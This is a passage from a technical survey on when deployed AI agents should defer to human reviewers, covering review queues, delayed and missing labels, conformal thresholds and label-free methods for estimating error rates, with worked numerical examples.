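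Trinh and colleagues then tried a detector of unusual observations, applied either to the raw image or to the agent's internal features. It did better, especially with the internal features, but asking for help at random moments worked about as well and clearly better than the uncertainty measures. They suspect that random requests work because many come early, before the agent has missed the coin.

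Two policies were trained on the test levels to decide when to ask, in order to find out what was possible. One received the image. It asked in 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal features. It asked in 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without, mostly near ledges, where many of the coins happened to be. Both did very well, but the second seems to have had no information about the coin, probably because the original agent had never needed any to earn its reward.

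Two scenes that differ only in the coin would be almost no distance apart in such features. Under local generalization, the mentor's action in one would then have to be almost equally good in the other. It isn't, so the formula could hold only with an enormous L. Storing more of the mentor's answers wouldn't fix this. The experiment shows how the main assumption of Plaut and colleagues can fail, though it doesn't test their algorithm, since the agent didn't learn from the help it received. Random queries are the better safeguard here because they don't depend on the features.

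The difficulty extends beyond one game. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back, using 19 environments where the test tasks differed from the training tasks. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of a policy trained with access to the expert and the test tasks.

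The agents in that study had no access to the expert during training, so there were no labels for choosing a threshold. To simulate the situation, Danesh and colleagues trained a weaker agent on a few tasks, used the fully trained agent as the expert, and chose the settings that worked best for this pair. An operator could do the same before launch, but would need a rough idea of how badly the agent will do on the new tasks, which is often what the operator wants to find out.

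### What a disagreement with the mentor means

Even if the agent saw the mentor's action in every case, that action would be an imperfect label. It shows what the mentor would do, which may be wrong or only one of several right actions.

Cohen and Hutter give an example in which an agent differs harmlessly from its mentor. The mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, and the reward is 1 for heads and 0.5 for tails. Their agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high β is. If it always chose heads, it would get a third more reward than the mentor, yet a comparison of their actions would count half of its choices as errors. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues count every mismatch as a mistake when they update their weights. Their theory also assumes that the mentor always does the same thing in the same situation, so it doesn't cover a mentor who tosses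 coins.

The mentor can also be wrong. If each case has one right action, the agent differs from the mentor in a share d of cases, and the mentor is wrong in a share m, then the agent's true error rate is between |d − m| and d + m. With d at 5% and m at 3%, the range is 2% to 8%.

The agent's true error rate within that range depends on whether the agent and the mentor make the same mistakes. If there are only two actions and the mistakes are independent, the true rate is (d − m)/(1 − 2m). But an agent that learned from the mentor will probably have learned some of the mentor's mistakes too, and comparing the two can't reveal those.

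The table covers the 800 autonomous actions from the first section, of which 40 were wrong. We assume the operator somehow knows what the mentor would have done in all of them.

| Mentor | Disagreements | Estimated error rate | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right, with one right action per case | 40 | 5% | 5% |
| Always right, but 80 of the agent's right actions differ from the mentor's | 120 | 15% | 5% |
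| Wrong in 3% of cases, unrelated to the agent's mistakes | about 62 | 7.7% | 5% |
| Wrong in 24 cases, in which the agent makes the same mistake | 16 | 2% | 5% |

The 15% in the second row is also the true error rate after the shift in the first section, so an operator who sees it can't tell a dangerous change from a difference in style. The threshold update also responds to both in the same way. With a target of 4% of all cases and a steady disagreement rate of 15%, the threshold rises until the agent acts on only about 27% of cases, down from 80%. The mentor's workload more than triples, although the agent was already meeting its target.

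In the last row, the estimate is only 1.6% of all cases, so the threshold falls and the agent defers less, even though its true error rate is already at the limit. The regret guarantees don't prevent this, because regret is measured relative to the mentor, and an agent that copies every one of the mentor's mistakes has none. Plaut and colleagues respond that high-stakes applications need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications that have no such mentor.

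An operator can correct the estimate by asking a more reliable judge to check a random sample of cases. Checking only the disagreements would identify the harmless ones but miss every shared mistake. In the last row, the 784 agreements include 24 shared mistakes, so a random sample of 100 agreements would contain about three.

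## Review queues: labels that arrive late

The mentors in the earlier examples answer as soon as the agent defers. A busy mentor has other cases to finish first, so a deferred case waits in a queue until the mentor reviews and labels it. Until then, the agent keeps making decisions without that label. Each deferral also lengthens the queue, which delays later labels.

Saketos and colleagues study a language model in this position. At most one question arrives per round, and the model gives an answer with one of K confidence levels. The agent either returns the answer and never learns whether it was right, or defers the question to a queue with limited room. It incurs a penalty for each wrong answer it returns, each deferral, and each round a question spends waiting.

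The best decision therefore depends on the queue as well as on confidence. In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a deferral and 0.03 for each round of waiting, and the mentor has a 35% chance of finishing a case in each round. If the queue is empty, the expected penalty for deferring is about 0.31, including the wait, so the model should defer only if its chance of being right is below 69%. This threshold falls to 44% with three cases waiting and to 9% with seven. These figures apply to the last round of a run. The thresholds are lower in earlier rounds, because an extra case also delays cases that haven't arrived yet.

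Their method is KL-PBD (the letters stand for Kullback–Leibler and pessimistic Bellman deferral). In each round, it does the following:

1. For each confidence level, work out the cautious accuracy estimate from the first section, using only the reviews the mentor has finished.
2. Treat these low values as the true accuracies, and work backward from the last round to find what adding a case to the current queue would cost.
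3. Defer if the expected cost of a wrong answer is higher than that.

For step 1, let n be the number of finished reviews at a level and a the share in which the model was right. The estimate is the smallest q for which

n × [a ln(a/q) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − q))] ≤ ln T + ln ln T,

where T is the planned number of rounds. The expression in square brackets measures how surprising a record with average a would be if the true accuracy were q.

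### Why the plain average fails

Suppose the mentor answers at once, so that there is no penalty for waiting and the limit is 75%. At one confidence level the model is right 70% of the time, so the agent should defer every case at that level. There is a 34% chance that the first three labels all show a right answer. If they do, the plain average is 100%, and the agent stops deferring at that level and may never resume, which is the lock-in from the first section. An agent that trusts the average after a single label gets stuck in at least 70% of runs.

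With a horizon of 10,000 rounds, the pessimistic estimate after three correct labels is about 2%. Reaching 80% takes about 52 correct labels in a row.

This caution adds the most loss at levels where the model is only slightly better than the limit. At a level where the model is 95% accurate, KL-PBD needs about 80 reviews before it stops deferring, and each unnecessary review adds 0.20 more loss than returning the answer, for a total of 16. At 80% accuracy, it needs about 1,630 reviews, each adding 0.05 more loss, for a total of about 82.

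The regret bounds follow the same pattern. Regret here is the extra loss compared with a policy that knows every accuracy in advance. If every level's accuracy is at least γ away from the limits, regret grows like K ln(T)/γ. Without that condition, it grows like √(KT), up to logarithmic factors. Saketos and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on these rates in general, up to logarithmic factors in the second case.

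### Three sets of questions

They tested KL-PBD on grade-school math (GSM8K), competition math (NuminaMath) and medical exam questions (MedMCQA). Each model answered every question 20 times, and its confidence score was the share of answers that matched the most common one. The reference answers stood in for the mentor. The table gives the average regret after 100,000 questions, measured in wrong answers. The third column uses the plain average instead of the pessimistic estimate, and the last column uses the confidence score as the accuracy.

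| Model and questions | KL-PBD | Plain average | Score taken at face value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 100 | 426 | 256 |
| Qwen3-4B, NuminaMath | 424 | 1,057 | 232 |
| Qwen3-4B, MedMCQA | 100 | 2,237 | 2,579 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 288 | 1,468 | 146 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, NuminaMath | 452 | 1,264 | 529 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MedMCQA | 106 | 2,443 | 1,501 |

KL-PBD did better than the plain average every time. But in two of the four math tests, the agent would have done even better by trusting the score and learning nothing. The score was informative there, so the gains from learning over 100,000 questions didn't make up for the losses incurred while learning. On the medical questions, the score was nearly useless. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%.

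A less cautious variant, KL-PBD+, had 25% to 71% of KL-PBD's regret in these six tests, but the regret bounds above are for KL-PBD. Those bounds are also very loose. For these settings, the worst-case bound is about 23,000, or 50 times KL-PBD's highest regret in the table.

The plain average's results depend on luck, which can't be seen from its mean regret. With a third model on NuminaMath, its regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 over 100 runs and was higher in the runs with fewer deferrals. Ignoring the queue led to even higher regret. A similar method that ignored waiting cases until the queue was full had a regret of about 7,600 with the larger model on MedMCQA, compared with 100 for KL-PBD.

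The researchers drew the questions at random from fixed collections, so accuracy at each level never changed. In practice, it may change with the length of the queue. KL-PBD defers some levels only when the queue is short, so all the labels for those levels come from quiet periods. Suppose an outage lengthens the queue and also brings unusual questions, and at one such level the model is right 60% of the time in quiet periods and 40% in busy ones. The agent estimates 60% from the reviews, so with three cases waiting and a limit of 44%, it answers by itself. It should defer because its actual accuracy is now 40%, but it has no labels from busy periods.

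### A reserved place in the queue

Social media platforms have the same shortage of reviewers on a much larger scale. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or 4 million posts per reviewer each month. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, model a platform that decides whether to keep or remove each post and whether to send it to reviewers. In their model, reviewers are always right, and the platform gets labels only for the posts it sends them.

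If the platform knew how harmful each type of post tends to be, it could send a post to review whenever the expected benefit to that post outweighed the congestion. Lykouris and Weng measure congestion by the number of posts of the same type already waiting. When the platform still has to learn how harmful each type is, this rule undervalues labels, because a label also improves decisions about later posts.

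Suppose leaving up a harmful post counts as a loss of 1, and so does removing a harmless one. For one type of post, the few labels so far suggest that between 30% and 80% are harmful. The best guess is 55%, so the platform removes them all. The average loss per post would be at most 0.8 from keeping them and at most 0.7 from removing them, so a review can prevent a loss of at most 0.7. If reviewing other posts could prevent a loss of 0.75 per post, reviewers never get to this type.

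If only 35% of these posts are harmful, removing one has an expected loss of 0.65, while keeping it has an expected loss of 0.35. Removing the next 10,000 would therefore lose the platform 3,000 more than keeping them. Reviewing 100 of them would take reviewer time worth 75 and estimate the harmful share with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is precise enough to show that the platform should keep them.

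Starting from an optimistic estimate of what a review can save doesn't solve this, because 0.7 is already the optimistic estimate. Lykouris and Weng add a second, reserved queue. A post enters it if the platform could still be making a serious mistake about which side that type of post belongs on. Reviewers take posts from this queue first, but it never holds more than one post, so it can't use up their time.

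With K types of post, the average regret of this method grows at most like √(Kℓ) + Kℓ/√T, apart from logarithmic factors, where ℓ is the longest time a post stays in view and T is the number of rounds. The second term comes from learning and shrinks as T grows. The first remains however long the platform runs, because there still aren't enough reviewers. Relying only on the AI or only on reviewers can be much worse, because average regret can then grow in proportion to ℓ.

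The reserved queue is for types of post the platform is still unsure about. Once the labels for a type clearly favor one side, posts of that type stop qualifying, so the platform may miss a later change. An operator could use some of the reserved places for randomly chosen posts the platform is confident about.

### Delay that the agent causes

In a review queue, the agent's own deferrals delay the labels. Lykouris and Weng point out that most work on learning from late feedback assumes delays that don't depend on the agent's actions. A court, for example, learns on the hearing date whether a defendant appeared, no matter how many other people the judge released.

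Suppose the agent from the first section handles 1,000 cases a day. It defers 200 because of low confidence and another 40 at random, but its mentor can review only 220, so the queue grows by 20 cases a day. After 30 days, 600 cases are waiting, and a new one waits almost three days.

If errors increase and the agent raises its threshold, it may defer 300 cases a day. If the queue starts empty, 800 cases are waiting after ten days, and labels arrive more than three and a half days late. Meanwhile, the update still uses labels from cases deferred before the threshold rose. It may raise the threshold again in response to errors that the new threshold already prevents, which lengthens the queue further.

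The mentor could review the 40 random cases first. Their labels would then arrive on the same day, and only the ordinary deferrals would wait. The review order can depend on any information the software already has, but Saketos and colleagues assume it doesn't depend on the labels. A mentor who skims the queue and starts with the answers that look wrong would break that assumption, and the first labels would make the agent look worse than it is.

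### Updating a threshold on old labels

In the simplest kind of outside delay, every label arrives the same number of rounds late. El Halabi and Brandt (2026) analyze Gibbs and Candès's update under this delay in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*. If labels are five rounds late, the result of round 1 sets the error level for round 6, and the result of round 6 sets the level for round 11. Another sequence runs through rounds 2, 7 and 12. The delayed method is therefore five copies of the ordinary update taking turns, and each keeps its average error rate near the target.

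For a delay of τ rounds, a target α and a step size γ, with every sequence starting at α (and α at most one half), their bound on the gap between the average error rate and the target becomes

τ × ((1 − α)/γ + 1)/T.

With a delay of ten rounds, it therefore takes ten times as many rounds to reach the same guarantee. For the step of 0.005 used in the first section, the bound falls to 18 percentage points after 10,000 rounds instead of 1,000.

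Much of this increase comes from keeping the sequences separate. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* gives a bound for one shared cutoff that moves whenever a label arrives. Pending labels can push this cutoff past its usual limits, but only by about γ each, so the delay adds roughly τ/T to the bound instead of multiplying it. With the same step size and scores between 0 and 1, the gap after 1,000 rounds is at most about 21 percentage points. Both results assume that every label eventually arrives, so an agent with a mentor would still need random deferral and weights.

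Late labels may not help with the current case, even when the long-run average is good. El Halabi and Brandt therefore calculate the ratio τ/L, where τ is the delay and L is the memory, the time over which past errors remain informative about future ones.

In one kind of simulated series, each forecast error equals a fixed multiple of the previous one plus fresh noise. If the multiple is 0.95, the memory is about 20 rounds, and errors ten rounds apart still have a 60% correlation. If it is 0.6, the memory is about two rounds, and the correlation after ten is 0.6%. A ten-round delay is tolerable in the first series, but in the second the label arrives too late to give much information about the current error.

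The ratio explained the quality of the prediction intervals well in series of this kind. It worked less well when the typical size of the errors varied over time or the series switched between regimes, though it still helped show when rescaling the intervals was worthwhile. A single abrupt change has no steady memory to compare with the delay, so El Halabi and Brandt measured how long coverage took to recover.

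Their analysis also suggests a step size, the square root of twice the expected change in the ideal error level during the delay. An expected change of 0.0002 gives a step of 0.02, and one of 0.02 gives a step of 0.2. Longer delays usually allow more change, so they call for larger steps. This step size is only a starting point, because it minimizes an upper bound that assumes a stable long-run pattern.

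Old labels may also describe a model that the operator has since replaced. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) presents an alarm for systems whose operators keep changing them, but it covers late labels only while the configuration stays fixed. In one of the paper's simulations, the operator replaced a model with a weaker one. A threshold based on the old model's scores gave the new model a miss rate of 15.4%, above the 10% target. Calibrating the new model on fresh labels kept the rate at 8.9%.

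### Following only some of the pending cases

A late label is lost if nobody is still following the case when it arrives. A hospital can follow up a limited number of patients, and a system may have room for only a few unfinished cases. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* deals with a predictor that can follow at most K pending cases at a time.

Its method randomly chooses whether to follow each new case and for how long. When a label arrives, it divides the correction to the cutoff by the probability of having followed the case that long. This extends the weighted update for the robot to labels that are both late and incomplete. If only the maximum delay is known, the best version under the paper's bound follows a random share p of cases until their labels arrive and ignores the rest.

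If p is too low, few labels arrive and each gets a large weight. If p is too high, all the places fill up and the system has to turn away new cases that it meant to follow. These losses depend on how long earlier labels took, so the weights no longer correct for them.

Suppose a run has 100,000 rounds, labels take up to 100 rounds to arrive, and the system has room for ten pending cases. The bound is lowest when the system follows about 2.2% of cases, which leaves about eight of the ten places empty on average. The bound then allows a gap of about 0.6 percentage points between the error rate and the target, not counting the usual term for the starting cutoff. If the system followed 10% of cases, it could fill all ten places on average, and the bound would be useless. With room for every pending case, the allowed gap would be about 0.1 points.

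Ten places do nearly as well as a hundred in this example. In general, the gap shrinks like (d/T)^(K/(K+1)), where K is the number of places and d is the longest delay. One place gives a square-root rate, and about ln(T/d) places, or about seven here, are enough to match the rate of a system that follows everything.

If the operator knows how the delays are distributed, the system can stop following old cases whose labels are unlikely to arrive soon. The guarantee then depends on the average delay instead of the longest one. This version assumes the delay doesn't depend on whether the answer was right. If wrong answers take longer to discover, the system will stop following many of them before their labels arrive. The system can avoid this problem by following the chosen cases until the longest possible delay has passed.

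### When errors surface later than successes

Suppose a shop's assistant gives 1,000 answers a week and 10% are wrong. Customers quickly confirm answers that work, but the shop often learns of a wrong answer only when a delivery fails. After one week, labels have arrived for 80% of the right answers but only 30% of the wrong ones. The remaining labels arrive in the second week.

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Error rate |
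|---|---|---|---|
| All answers from one week | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| Labeled after one week | 720 | 30 | 4% |
| Still unlabeled then | 180 | 70 | 28% |

An operator who looks at last week's labels would conclude that the assistant is wrong only 4% of the time and might lower the deferral threshold. Dividing by the overall label rate of 75% doesn't help, just as it didn't with the robot's selective teacher.

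The operator could instead count labels by the week they arrive. If nothing changes, this gives an error rate of 10%, because late errors from the previous week make up for this week's missing ones. But if the error rate jumps to 30%, only 18% of the labels that arrive that week show an error.

Waiting two weeks for complete labels gives correct counts, but late. A faster correction weights each label by the inverse of its arrival rate, so each wrong answer counts 1/0.3 times and each right one 1/0.8 times, which gives 100 wrong answers and 900 right ones. The operator can estimate the two arrival rates from older weeks whose labels are complete, but the correction fails if errors start to surface more slowly.

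None of this is necessary if, among cases that look alike beforehand, the delay is independent of whether the answer was right. The labels that have arrived are then a fair sample of each kind of case. A first-come, first-served queue with equal review times satisfies this condition. The condition can fail if hard cases take longer to review and the agent's confidence doesn't fully reflect how hard they are. Saketos and colleagues assume equal review times and suggest varying them in future work.

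*Delay Complexity Dimension* (Gaikwad, 2026) examines how many cases a learner needs when labels arrive late and the learner stops waiting for them after a fixed window. The number depends on effective coverage, the share of the initial uncertainty about the labels that the learner has resolved by the end of the window. Under the independence condition, effective coverage equals the share of labels that have arrived, which is 75% in the shop example. When the condition fails, the learner can also learn from a label's absence. If every right answer were confirmed within a week, any answer still unconfirmed after that would be wrong, and effective coverage would be 100%.

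A missing label can also increase uncertainty. In the shop example, a typical answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, but an unlabeled one has a 28% chance. Measured by entropy, effective coverage is only 54%. Gaikwad's formula divides the complexity of the learner's rules by effective coverage, so the learner would need about 38% more cases than if it were 75%. However, he proves matching upper and lower bounds only for a family of problems in which the two labels are about equally common, so lopsided cases like this one remain open.

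In his simulations, about 71% of labels arrived within the window, and labels for one class arrived faster than labels for the other. Even with 6,400 cases, dropping the unlabeled ones or treating them as negative left the error rate about 2.5 percentage points above the best rule's. Weighting the two classes separately removed the bias. A method that also used the unlabeled cases did better still, but it was given the true pattern of delays, which an operator would have to estimate.

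Records of about 16 million ad clicks from the company Criteo show a similar effect outside simulations. A purchase can come up to 30 days after a click, so early on, many future buyers look like people who won't buy. After 12 hours, the labels had resolved about 45% of the uncertainty about who would buy, compared with 98% after 30 days. A classifier trained on the early labels was slightly worse at ranking buyers than one trained on the final outcomes.

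An operator can also pay to get some labels sooner. Gaikwad considers two ways to choose which ones, either at random or by favoring cases where the candidate rules disagree and the label would probably come too late. Favoring those cases trained better classifiers in his simulations, but only random choice gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate without further weighting. If the shop sends a random 40 of its 1,000 weekly answers to the front of the review queue, the estimate has a standard error of about 4.7 percentage points after one week and 1.5 after ten. Delays in the other labels don't affect this estimate, even if errors are slower to surface.

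## Estimating the error rate on cases nobody labeled

Every label in a review queue takes some of the mentor's time, but software can record the case, the agent's answer and its confidence for every autonomous action with almost no overhead. Several methods are designed to estimate the error rate from these records without new labels. Most come from research on classifiers applied to new data, such as an X-ray model at a second hospital, where images are plentiful but labels are expensive. The methods compare the new cases with older, labeled ones, and each assumes that some property of the model is the same on both sets.

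### From confidence to an error rate

Suppose an agent got 90% of its test cases right before launch, with an average confidence of 94%. On this month's unlabeled cases, its average confidence is 91%.

The simplest estimate treats average confidence as accuracy, which gives an error rate of 9%. This works if the agent is well calibrated, meaning it is right on 90% of the cases to which it assigns 90% confidence. But this agent was already overconfident by 4 points in the test. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, a 2026 paper, warns that overconfidence can make this method underestimate errors.

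Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, use the change in confidence instead of its level. Their difference of confidences (DoC) gives

new accuracy = old accuracy − (old average confidence − new average confidence).

In the example, this is 90% − 3%, or 87%, so the estimated error rate is 13%. The formula assumes the agent is still overconfident by 4 points.

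Guillory and colleagues tested 12 image classifiers on six natural shifts, including sketches and artistic renditions of familiar objects. The formula missed the true accuracy by 7.2 percentage points on average, compared with 9.2 for average confidence. Adding a regression fitted on artificially distorted images reduced the formula's error to 5.0 points. But on ImageNet-A, photos that other researchers collected to defeat classifiers, even this version missed by 38.9 points.

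Average thresholded confidence (ATC), from Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, counts cases instead of averaging their confidence:

1. On the labeled cases, find the cutoff t for which the share of cases with confidence below t equals the error rate.
2. On the new cases, take the share with confidence below t as the estimated error rate.

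If the agent got 10% of the test cases wrong and 10% of them had a confidence below 0.70, t is 0.70. If 16% of this month's cases fall below 0.70, the estimated error rate is 16%. This cutoff is separate from the deferral threshold, and the cases below it needn't be the ones the agent got wrong. ATC only assumes that the number of cases below the cutoff still matches the number of errors on the new data.

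The same records have now produced estimates of 9%, 13% and 16%, and they don't show which is closest. In tests by Garg and colleagues, the version of ATC that usually did best had average errors of 0.8 to 7.1 points across 12 combinations of dataset and shift. It missed by 7 to 18 points when the categories stayed the same but contained new kinds of object.

### Agreement between models

Another approach compares several models. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, noticed that when neural networks get less accurate on new data, they often also agree with each other less, and by a predictable amount. Their basic method is as follows:

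1. Run several networks on the old labeled data and the new unlabeled data.
2. For every pair of networks, work out how often they give the same answer on each dataset.
3. Fit a straight line that predicts new agreement from old agreement.
4. Apply the same line to each network's known accuracy on the old data.

The method fits the line on a probit scale, which replaces each percentage with the point on a standard bell curve that has that percentage of the area to its left, so 95% becomes 1.645. For CIFAR-10.2, a re-creation of a well-known set of small photos, the agreement line had a slope of 0.839 and an intercept of −0.226. For a network with 95% accuracy on the original photos, the estimated accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 is 0.839 × 1.645 − 0.226, or about 1.15 on the probit scale, which converts back to 88%. The line through the true accuracies gives 84%, so the estimate is 4 points too high.

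The method assumes that accuracy follows the same line as agreement. Baek and colleagues found that when the agreement points were widely scattered around their line, the accuracies were too, which provides a partial check on this assumption. The table gives the average errors they report, in percentage points, for a refined version of their method and for the two confidence methods.

| New data | Does agreement follow a line? | Agreement line | ATC | DoC without regression |
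|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-created small photos (CIFAR-10.2) | Yes | 3.9 | 4.4 | 7.6 |
| Re-created larger photos (ImageNetV2) | Yes | 2.1 | 1.1 | 11.5 |
| Satellite images | Yes | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 |
| Cancer tissue | No | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.6 |
| Wildlife cameras | No | 5.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 |

Their text claims an error of at most 2 points where the line holds, which the first row contradicts.

Agreement can fall along with accuracy only if the networks make different mistakes. This is harder to achieve with copies of a large pretrained model, because they share most of what they learned. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) compared ways of making such copies differ. Changing the order of the training data or training on different subsets left the copies agreeing too often on new data. Only starting the final layer from random values reliably made the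 agreement line match the accuracy line.

### Harder shifts and language models

These methods look weaker in more recent tests. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) evaluated ten of them, including ATC, DoC and agreement, on 29 datasets with 1,444 trained models. Most methods ranked performance well under artificial distortions such as blur, which earlier studies had mostly used, but they generally failed on natural shifts, such as a new camera location or a different mix of people.

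Class imbalance also makes the error rate harder to estimate. A classifier that rarely sees harmful prompts in training may be overconfident when it says "safe" and underconfident when it says "harmful". Applying one correction to all cases can then give an accurate estimate of overall accuracy but not of the accuracy for each class. In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) correct each class separately and combine several confidence scores. They report that this reduced the estimation error by 43% on real-world classification tasks.

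*Entropy Sentinel* (Memoli Buffa and Del Corro, 2026) tested nine language models on ten sets of math and science questions. It measured uncertainty by entropy, which is high when a model gives many possible next tokens (pieces of words) similar probabilities. It used labels from one to four sets to estimate accuracy on the others. ATC's estimates had a median error of 8 to 20 percentage points, depending on how it summarized the uncertainty. Even an 8-point error is too large for an operator who wants to know whether the selective risk is 5% or 15%.

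They also trained a small classifier on ten of these summaries. Its median error was 9 points when its labels came from one easy set and one very hard set, but 14 when both sets were of medium difficulty. The estimates still put the question sets in roughly the right order, so an operator could use them to find a model's weakest topics. For open-ended conversations, the estimates followed an AI judge's scores for only four of the nine models. All nine were small by current standards, with 3 to 20 billion parameters.

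A method that is well calibrated on familiar data may not stay that way when the data shifts. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement to calibrate a model's confidence without labels. When the language of the math problems changed, its main method had a calibration error of 0.08, compared with 0.14 for the model's raw token probabilities. But another version, which had been well calibrated on familiar data, did worse than the raw probabilities when the math dataset changed.

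Methods that rely on agreement have a further problem, because language models often make the same mistakes. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), more accurate models share mistakes more often. In one extreme case, two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found something similar on multiple-choice legal questions. Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. An operator who took agreement as a sign of correctness would count many of these shared mistakes as right answers.

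### Two worlds with the same records

Better models or more data might make these estimates more accurate, but no method can work for every shift. Suppose a spam filter flags every email that contains a link. In a labeled sample of 1,000 emails, links appear in 400 of the 500 spam emails and 50 of the 500 normal ones, so the filter misses 100 spam emails and wrongly flags 50 normal ones, an error rate of 15%. The next month, nobody labels the emails, and only 240 of 1,000 contain a link.

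Perhaps less spam is arriving, but links are as common as before in both spam and normal email. Then the 240 emails with links must come from 200 spam emails (160 with links) and 800 normal ones (80 with links). The filter misses 40 spam emails and flags 80 normal ones, so its error rate is 12%.

Alternatively, the spam rate may be unchanged both for emails with a link and for emails without one. The filter would then be wrong on 11.1% of the 240 emails it flags and 18.2% of the 760 it lets through, which is about 165 errors, or 16.5% of all 1,000 emails.

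The filter has improved in one world and got worse in the other, although the emails and the filter's decisions look the same in both. Any method that uses only these records must give the same estimate in both worlds, so it is wrong in at least one. Researchers call the first kind of change label shift and the second covariate shift. Garg and colleagues use this pair to show that no single method can handle both. They also prove more generally that, without further assumptions about the classifier, the old data, the new inputs and the assumptions about the shift determine its accuracy only if they also determine how likely each answer is to be right for every new input. Estimating accuracy is then as hard as finding the best possible classifier.

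With no limit on the shift, the error rate could be anything from 0% to 100%, as with the 800 unlabeled cases in the first section. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies shifts that involve something the model can't infer from the text.

### Labels from the wrong side of the threshold

The X-ray model at the second hospital has labels from the first hospital for both clear and doubtful images. A deployed agent that defers gets labels only for cases below its deferral threshold, but the operator needs to estimate its error rate on the cases above it.

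For the thousand cases from the first section, ATC would estimate that the agent made no errors on its own, whatever the true error rate was. The mentor overruled the agent in 60 of the 200 deferred cases, so t is the confidence below which 30% of the deferred cases fall. All deferred cases have a confidence below 0.80, so t is below 0.80 too, and no autonomous case can fall below t.

DoC isn't much better. Suppose the average confidence is 65% on the deferred cases and 93% on the autonomous ones. DoC adds that 28-point difference to the 70% accuracy on the deferred cases, which gives an estimated accuracy of 98% and an error rate of 2% on the autonomous ones. The true error rate is 5% before the shift and 15% after it, but the estimate stays at 2% because the agent's confidence hasn't changed. Reweighting the deferred cases to resemble the autonomous ones is impossible because it requires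 overlap between the two groups.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) illustrates how misleading such labels can be. A panel of language models checked 3,000 translations from Pali, a classical language of Buddhist texts, in a sample that deliberately included many risky-looking translations. The panel found major errors in 28.0% of the 500 riskiest translations and in 6.9% of the whole sample. Weighting each risk group by its size in the full collection lowered the estimate to 2.9%. Labels for the riskiest group alone would have given an estimate nearly ten times as high. The correction was possible because the sample included translations from every risk group.

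An operator could use labels from before launch, which cover both sides of the threshold but gradually go out of date. Another way to use the deferred cases is to have a second model judge the agent's answers, then correct for its mistakes in the same way as for chatbot users who misjudge answers. If the judge flags a fraction *a* of wrong answers, a fraction *b* of right ones and a fraction *F* of all the autonomous answers, the error rate on the autonomous answers is (*F* − *b*)/(*a* − *b*). The mentor's labels on the deferred cases provide *a* and *b*. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) finds that this estimate stays unbiased when the labeled cases are harder or easier than the new ones, while most alternatives don't. But the judge must make each kind of mistake as often on the new cases as on the labeled ones.

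Suppose the judge flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones on the deferred cases. If it does the same on the autonomous cases, it flags 13.5% of them before the shift, and the formula gives the correct error rate of 5%. But the judge may make the same mistakes that the agent makes confidently, and the deferred cases can't show whether it does. If it catches only 40% of the agent's errors on the autonomous cases, the formula gives 2.1% before the shift and 6.4% after it, when the true rate is 15%.

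### Prediction sets without labels

Prediction sets have the same problem. Standard conformal prediction chooses its score cutoff from labeled calibration cases. For 90% coverage, the cutoff is roughly the score below which 90% of those cases' right answers fall. The coverage guarantee requires the calibration cases and the new case to be exchangeable, which means that every order of the cases is equally likely. The score of the new case's right answer is then equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores, so it falls below the cutoff about 90% of the time. If new cases are harder than the calibration cases, high ranks become more likely and coverage falls.

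Without new labels, nobody can recompute the cutoff directly. *Adapting Conformal Prediction to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (Kasa, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) instead adjusts the scores based on how uncertain the model is about the new cases. In a simplified example, the cutoff is 0.6 and the model's typical uncertainty rises by half. Dividing every new score by 1.5 then expands each set to include all answers with an original score up to 0.9. In classification tests, the paper's two methods nearly matched methods that use labels. An earlier method, from *Test-time Recalibration of Conformal Predictors Under Distribution Shift Based on Unlabeled Examples* (2022), reduced the loss of coverage on natural shifts in ImageNet photos without new labels.

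The usual guarantee no longer applies, because the old right answers and the new ones aren't exchangeable and no labels confirm that 1.5 was the right factor. The adjustment works if errors grow with uncertainty as expected, but in the shift from the first section, uncertainty doesn't change. So if the agent's sets for the 800 autonomous cases contain one answer each, they stay the same while their coverage falls from 95% to 85%.

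*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) puts an upper limit on how much coverage can fall under a shift. Such a limit can be computed without labels because the right answer's score must lie between the lowest and highest scores of all the candidates. But that range is very wide when the model is confident. If the score is 1 minus the model's probability, an answer with 95% probability scores 0.05 and a very unlikely one scores almost 1.

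Some labels from the new data are necessary if the shift can take any form. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) proves this for prediction sets that must reach their target coverage within each class and still be small enough to use. As with the spam filter, the correct cutoffs in its proof change while everything that can be observed without labels stays the same.

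### Correcting the estimate with random audits

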